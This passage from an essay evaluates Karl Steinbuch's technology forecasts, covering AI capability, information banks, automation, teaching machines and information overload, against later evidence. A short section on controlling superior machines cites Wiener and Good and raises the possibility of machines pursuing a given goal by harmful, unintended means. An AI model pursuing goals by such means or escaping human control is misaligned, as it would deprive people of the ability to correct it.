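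Machines can be compared with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. The best model of early 2025 succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people around 50 minutes, and this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. As of December 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. By Steinbuch's standard of performance, computers now exceed nearly everyone at some kinds of mental work.

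Forecasters disagree sharply about when AI will exceed people at mental work in general. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The institute polled its panel in the spring, and AI has improved quickly since then, but that can explain only part of a gap of more than twenty years. Both groups treat the event as still to come.

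Steinbuch's sentence about more "intelligent" computers is too vague to score because he gave no date and did not say whether a computer would have to surpass people at some mental tasks or all of them. Computers have done so at some tasks but not all, although a computer that surpasses people at every mental task looks much less far-fetched now than it did in 1971.

### Control of superior machines

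A search found nothing by Steinbuch on keeping such machines under human control. None of the 18 chapter titles in the last edition of *Automat und Mensch* refers to the subject, though he may have discussed it under another heading.

Steinbuch's closest statement on this subject is about politics. In *Falsch programmiert* he called for a model of a "cybernetic state" that would be perfectly rationalised but serve only conscious human goals. He wrote that people should not let supposed practical constraints confuse them, because the human being is the *kybernetes* (Greek for "helmsman") who sets the standards and goals. This is a demand rather than a forecast, and it concerns governments and officials, not machines that could outwit them.

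His technical work rests on a similar assumption. The Lernmatrix dipole adapted according to a scale of values it received from outside. Yet in 1962 Steinbuch had also predicted that automata would develop functions their designers had not thought of, which raises the question of what happens if a machine uses harmful means to pursue the goal it was given.

Others were already writing about how to control such machines. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if people could not interfere effectively with a machine's operation, they had better be sure that its purpose was the one they really wanted. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

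## Information networks, automation and teaching by computer

In his books on society, Steinbuch wrote about what people would do with computers, such as looking things up from home or learning from them. Seefried notes that he considered the computer the decisive tool of futures research but extended existing trends rather than running simulations himself. He expected computers to store ever more, as he had in 1959, and now also to become ever faster, and he was right about both. KIT credits him with showing that storage was growing exponentially, a year before Gordon Moore published his law about the number of components on a chip. KIT cites no text for this, so only his weaker forecast that storage would keep growing counts here.

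### How the period's forecasts had fared by 1980

Many people made similar forecasts in the 1960s, and most did badly at first. Ulrich, who headed the technology section of the West German employment agency's research institute, judged forecasts from the popular books and expert surveys of the time. He considered how precise each forecast was, how well it could be checked, how closely events matched it and how much it mattered for its field. He acknowledged that the ratings were personal. He put the hit rate at roughly 30% overall, with 50% for space travel, 40% for various scientific developments, 25% for computing and only 15% for automation. The forecasts about satellites and the moon landing did well because they described programmes already planned.

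Even a numerical forecast could be hard to judge. One book had predicted that by 1980 at the latest, computers would cost a twentieth of their price around 1970. Ulrich thought this realistic for individual machines, but the official price index for computing equipment, which averages over everything on sale, had fallen only from 100 to 79 by 1979. He also drew up ironic rules for forecasters who want to avoid criticism. One was to predict quantities that nobody counts, and his example was "complex teaching machines".

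Ulrich thought hit rates for individual forecasters were mostly pointless, because no one can tell whether a correct forecast shows skill or luck. That is a fair objection to scoring Steinbuch, and a good reason to examine his arguments as well as his results. Ulrich also calculated his percentages in 1980, when many of the forecasts he marked as failures, including Steinbuch's best-known idea, still had twenty years to come true if the deadline was 2000.

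### Information banks

As Seefried describes them, Steinbuch's "information banks" would gather data from large computer stores, statistical offices and similar sources. Government and administration would be the main users, but citizens could also call up data over the telephone network. The banks would be stores of knowledge open to everyone and would replace the old encyclopedias. KIT says they appear in *Die informierte Gesellschaft* (1966). Seefried suspects that Steinbuch was partly following the American futurist Herman Kahn. If KIT has the right book, he did not get the idea from Kahn's *The Year 2000*, published in 1967.

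In 1980 the forecast looked like a failure. Ulrich listed data banks connected to people's homes and the picture telephone among the things forecasters had expected in vain. Even legal and medical data banks for professionals were spreading more slowly than expected. In 1983 the West German post office launched Bildschirmtext, which sent pages of text over the telephone line to a television set. The post office expected about a million subscribers by 1986 and got about 60,000. France did much better with Minitel, partly because it gave the terminals away.

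By 2000 nearly 30% of Germans aged 14 and over used the internet, and most private users dialled in over a telephone line. Steinbuch's forecast that citizens would call up stored information by telephone therefore came true, though only just in time if "citizens" means more than a few enthusiasts.

Printed encyclopedias lasted longer. Wikipedia started in 2001, and the last printed edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* dates from 2010. This part of the forecast came true later than Steinbuch implied and in a different way, since volunteers rather than an office compile Wikipedia.

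KIT's comparison of the information banks with search engines is generous. An information bank stores data that somebody has selected, while a search engine links to pages that millions of people have published without needing approval. Nothing in Seefried's account suggests that Steinbuch expected the public to write most of the content.

Internet access has kept growing since 2000. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 6 billion people, roughly three quarters of the world's population, were online in 2025. In Germany, about 4% of people aged 16 to 74 had never used the internet in 2024.

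In *Maßlos informiert* (1978), Steinbuch discussed cable television and teletext under the heading "objects of dispute". West Germans were then arguing about whether to allow them. Broadcasters began testing teletext in 1980, and the first cable pilot project opened in Ludwigshafen in 1984. Another heading in the book, "Constantly present information", describes life with a smartphone well, but it gets no verdict because a heading is not a forecast.

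### Automation and jobs

Automation already worried many West Germans when Steinbuch began writing for a wide public. Hessler (2015), in *Die Ersetzung des Menschen*, a study of the debate in the 1950s and 1960s, describes the fear that the "electronic brain" would take over reason, which had seemed to set people apart from machines. Contributors to the journal of the German engineers' association tried to calm these fears by promising that people would remain masters of technology and that machines would free them from drudgery. Cyberneticists were less reassuring, because they questioned whether humans had a special position.

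Steinbuch contributed a paper on the development of computers, *Gedanken über die Entwicklung der Computer*, to a 1966 conference on how computers would change the structure of the economy. No forecast by him of how many jobs would disappear, or which ones, has come to light. The closest is a survey of experts by the Americans Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon, which impressed him and whose results he reported to his readers. Ulrich quotes a forecast from Helmer's book that the automation of office work and services would displace 25% of the existing workforce. Ulrich put question marks after "office work" and "services" because nobody could say exactly what they covered. Steinbuch reported the survey but did not make the forecast himself, so it is not counted for or against him.

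In *Falsch programmiert*, as Heyder quotes it, Steinbuch forecast that people would rely less and less on pre-programmed behaviour in situations thought out beforehand. They would instead have to act sensibly in situations that nobody could think out in advance. He used this forecast to argue for an education based on logic, semantics and cybernetics. The forecast was borne out, at least for paid work. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane showed that American work had shifted since 1970 away from routine tasks that follow explicit rules. The shift was strongest in the industries that computerised fastest.

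Steinbuch also thought computers were changing the thinking of his time more than any other technology, probably more than spaceflight or nuclear power. He reasoned that they greatly increase speed, memory and choice of methods, letting people examine rationally many problems they had considered irrational. He called the computer a "catalyst of enlightenment". This was a judgement about 1968 rather than a forecast, so it has no verdict here. It has aged well, though it was unfashionable in the year astronauts first flew around the moon.

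Steinbuch wrote that a society's stock of ideas would become a greater asset than its material resources. Companies in several rich countries now invest more in software, research and other intangibles than in buildings and machines, which is consistent with his forecast. But he didn't say how to measure a stock of ideas, so the forecast is too vague to score.

He also expected technical innovations to come ever faster, because a growing share of people would work in development and computers would make research more efficient. The number of researchers grew enormously, but Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each contributed far less. AI may now be reversing this. Steinbuch's argument left out the possibility that new ideas become harder to find. This forecast is also too vague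 to score, because he gave no measure of speed.

Automation did not cause mass unemployment in the period Steinbuch was writing about. Ulrich noted in 1980 that the enormous staff cuts feared in offices and printing had not happened. James Bessen later examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had eliminated only one, the lift operator. Many others shrank or changed radically. Germany had 429 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, one of the highest densities in the world, yet about 46 million people were employed there in 2025, close to the record.

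AI may turn out differently. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat. Also in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations and found that AI had practically no effect on their hours or earnings. Both studies use data from before the strongest current systems, so they provide little evidence about the next few years.

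### Machines that teach

Steinbuch was much more definite about schools. According to Seefried, he forecast that a "teaching automaton" would give each pupil information quickly and individually. It would divide the material into small steps, deliver them over telephone lines and test the pupil with multiple-choice questions. It would partly replace the teacher, at least in the *Volksschule*, the basic school that most West German children attended.

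The design combined two American ideas. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted steps so small that pupils would nearly always answer correctly, and he gave everyone the same sequence. Norman Crowder used multiple-choice questions to send pupils down different paths, which is the simplest way for a machine to adapt to a pupil. For example, a pupil who calculates 1/2 + 1/3 as 2/5 has probably added the numerators together and the denominators together, so the machine explains that mistake before going on.

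Steinbuch's former assistant Helmar Frank tried to build a science around such devices. He published *Kybernetische Grundlagen der Pädagogik* ("Cybernetic Foundations of Pedagogy") in 1962 and founded an institute in Berlin the following year. Cybernetic pedagogy, as he and others called the new field, treated teaching as the control of a system, in which the teacher or machine measures the pupil's progress towards a goal and chooses the next step accordingly. Frank described every lesson by six variables: its goal, subject matter, medium, the pupil's mind, the social setting, and the teaching algorithm (the rule for what comes next). He thought that once the other five were fixed, one could work out a suitable algorithm and hand it to a machine.

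He also wanted to calculate how much a pupil can take in. In information theory, a choice between n equally likely possibilities carries log₂ n bits, so the answer to a question with four equally likely options carries 2 bits. Frank put the limit of conscious intake at about 16 bits per second. A text contains less information for someone who already knows part of it, so Klaus Weltner, another member of the school, had pupils guess textbook passages letter by letter. The worse they guessed, the more information the passage held for them. This ingenious method measures how predictable a text is, but a pupil can find a sentence surprising without understanding it.

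This school of thought did not last. Ulrich listed teaching machines in schools among the innovations that arrived as predicted and then disappeared. In the early 1970s Frank moved to a publicly funded research centre in Paderborn that no longer exists, and he later devoted much of his energy to Esperanto. Felix von Cube, the other leading figure, turned to the biology of behaviour.

One reason for the failure was that writing the program is the hardest part, as Steinbuch had said in 1959. If each question has three wrong answers and each of them needs its own explanation, a course of 100 questions needs 300 explanations, and somebody has to foresee every mistake. Seefried instead criticises the multiple-choice machine for reflecting a binary idea of knowledge that recognises only right and wrong. This criticism is fair to Steinbuch's design, but it doesn't apply to later machines such as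 language models, which can respond to an answer in the pupil's own words without anyone writing the explanation beforehand.

Controlled trials suggest that such tutors can work well, depending on how they are set up. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students one topic in a well-designed class and another with an AI tutor at home. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly, but in a later exam without it they did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers largely avoided this drop but did not raise exam results. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, pupils who used a chatbot after school for six weeks, with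 teachers in the room to guide them, made clear gains.

None of these trials comes close to replacing a teacher of young children. German schools now employ more teachers per child than in the 1960s, when basic-school classes often had well over 30 pupils; primary classes now have about 21. Steinbuch's forecast that machines would partly replace teachers did not come true, unless one counts the practice exercises that many pupils now do on a tablet. His forecast of individual lessons called up over a network came true in the 2010s, later than he implied.

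### From the informed to the disinformed society

Twelve years after *Die informierte Gesellschaft*, Steinbuch published *Maßlos informiert*, subtitled "The Expropriation of Our Thinking". In it he wrote about the "scandal" of how information is produced, the destruction of experience and "the informational inadequacy of man". He published *Die desinformierte Gesellschaft* ("The Disinformed Society") in 1989.

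The worry was older than these books. Steinbuch's papers, under *Manuskripte 1970/71*, include a text from October 1971 on whether the media overtax the consumer. That December he sent off an article on information-bank systems and the future, so he was working on both subjects at around the same time. Ulrich, Lahner and Jooß had already connected them in *Analyse der Entwicklung der Datenverarbeitung* (1970), which cited an estimate that specialists published 60 million pages a year and that 95% of them went unnoticed. They argued that data banks would only postpone the problem, because people would soon need data banks of data banks, and suggested a kind of birth control for information.

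Steinbuch gave up the hope that people with more information would think more rationally. He had good reason to doubt this, because machines can store more every year while human attention stays the same. But he could have seen the problem much earlier, since he had written in 1961 that consciousness handles only a heavily compressed part of what the senses take in. His move to the right probably also contributed to his change of mind, since one heading in *Maßlos informiert* is "Media policy is power policy". There is no sign that he withdrew his technical forecasts, and the book still has a chapter on information as a factor of production.

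Ulrich saw the same weakness in the period's forecasters generally. They predicted technical details such as storage density quite accurately, but hardly anyone foresaw the social effects, including conflicts over data protection. He named Steinbuch's hopeful vision of an informed society and Orwell's fearful vision of a controlled one as the two extremes.

Whether the informed society arrived depends on what "informed" means. People can certainly find out more. In the United States, however, the Pew Research Center found in 2007 that the public knew roughly as much about current affairs as it had in 1989, before the web. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. This fits Steinbuch's later complaint better than his earlier hope, although people avoid the news for many reasons,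 including that it depresses them. Both the hope and the complaint are too vague to score because he set no measure for them.
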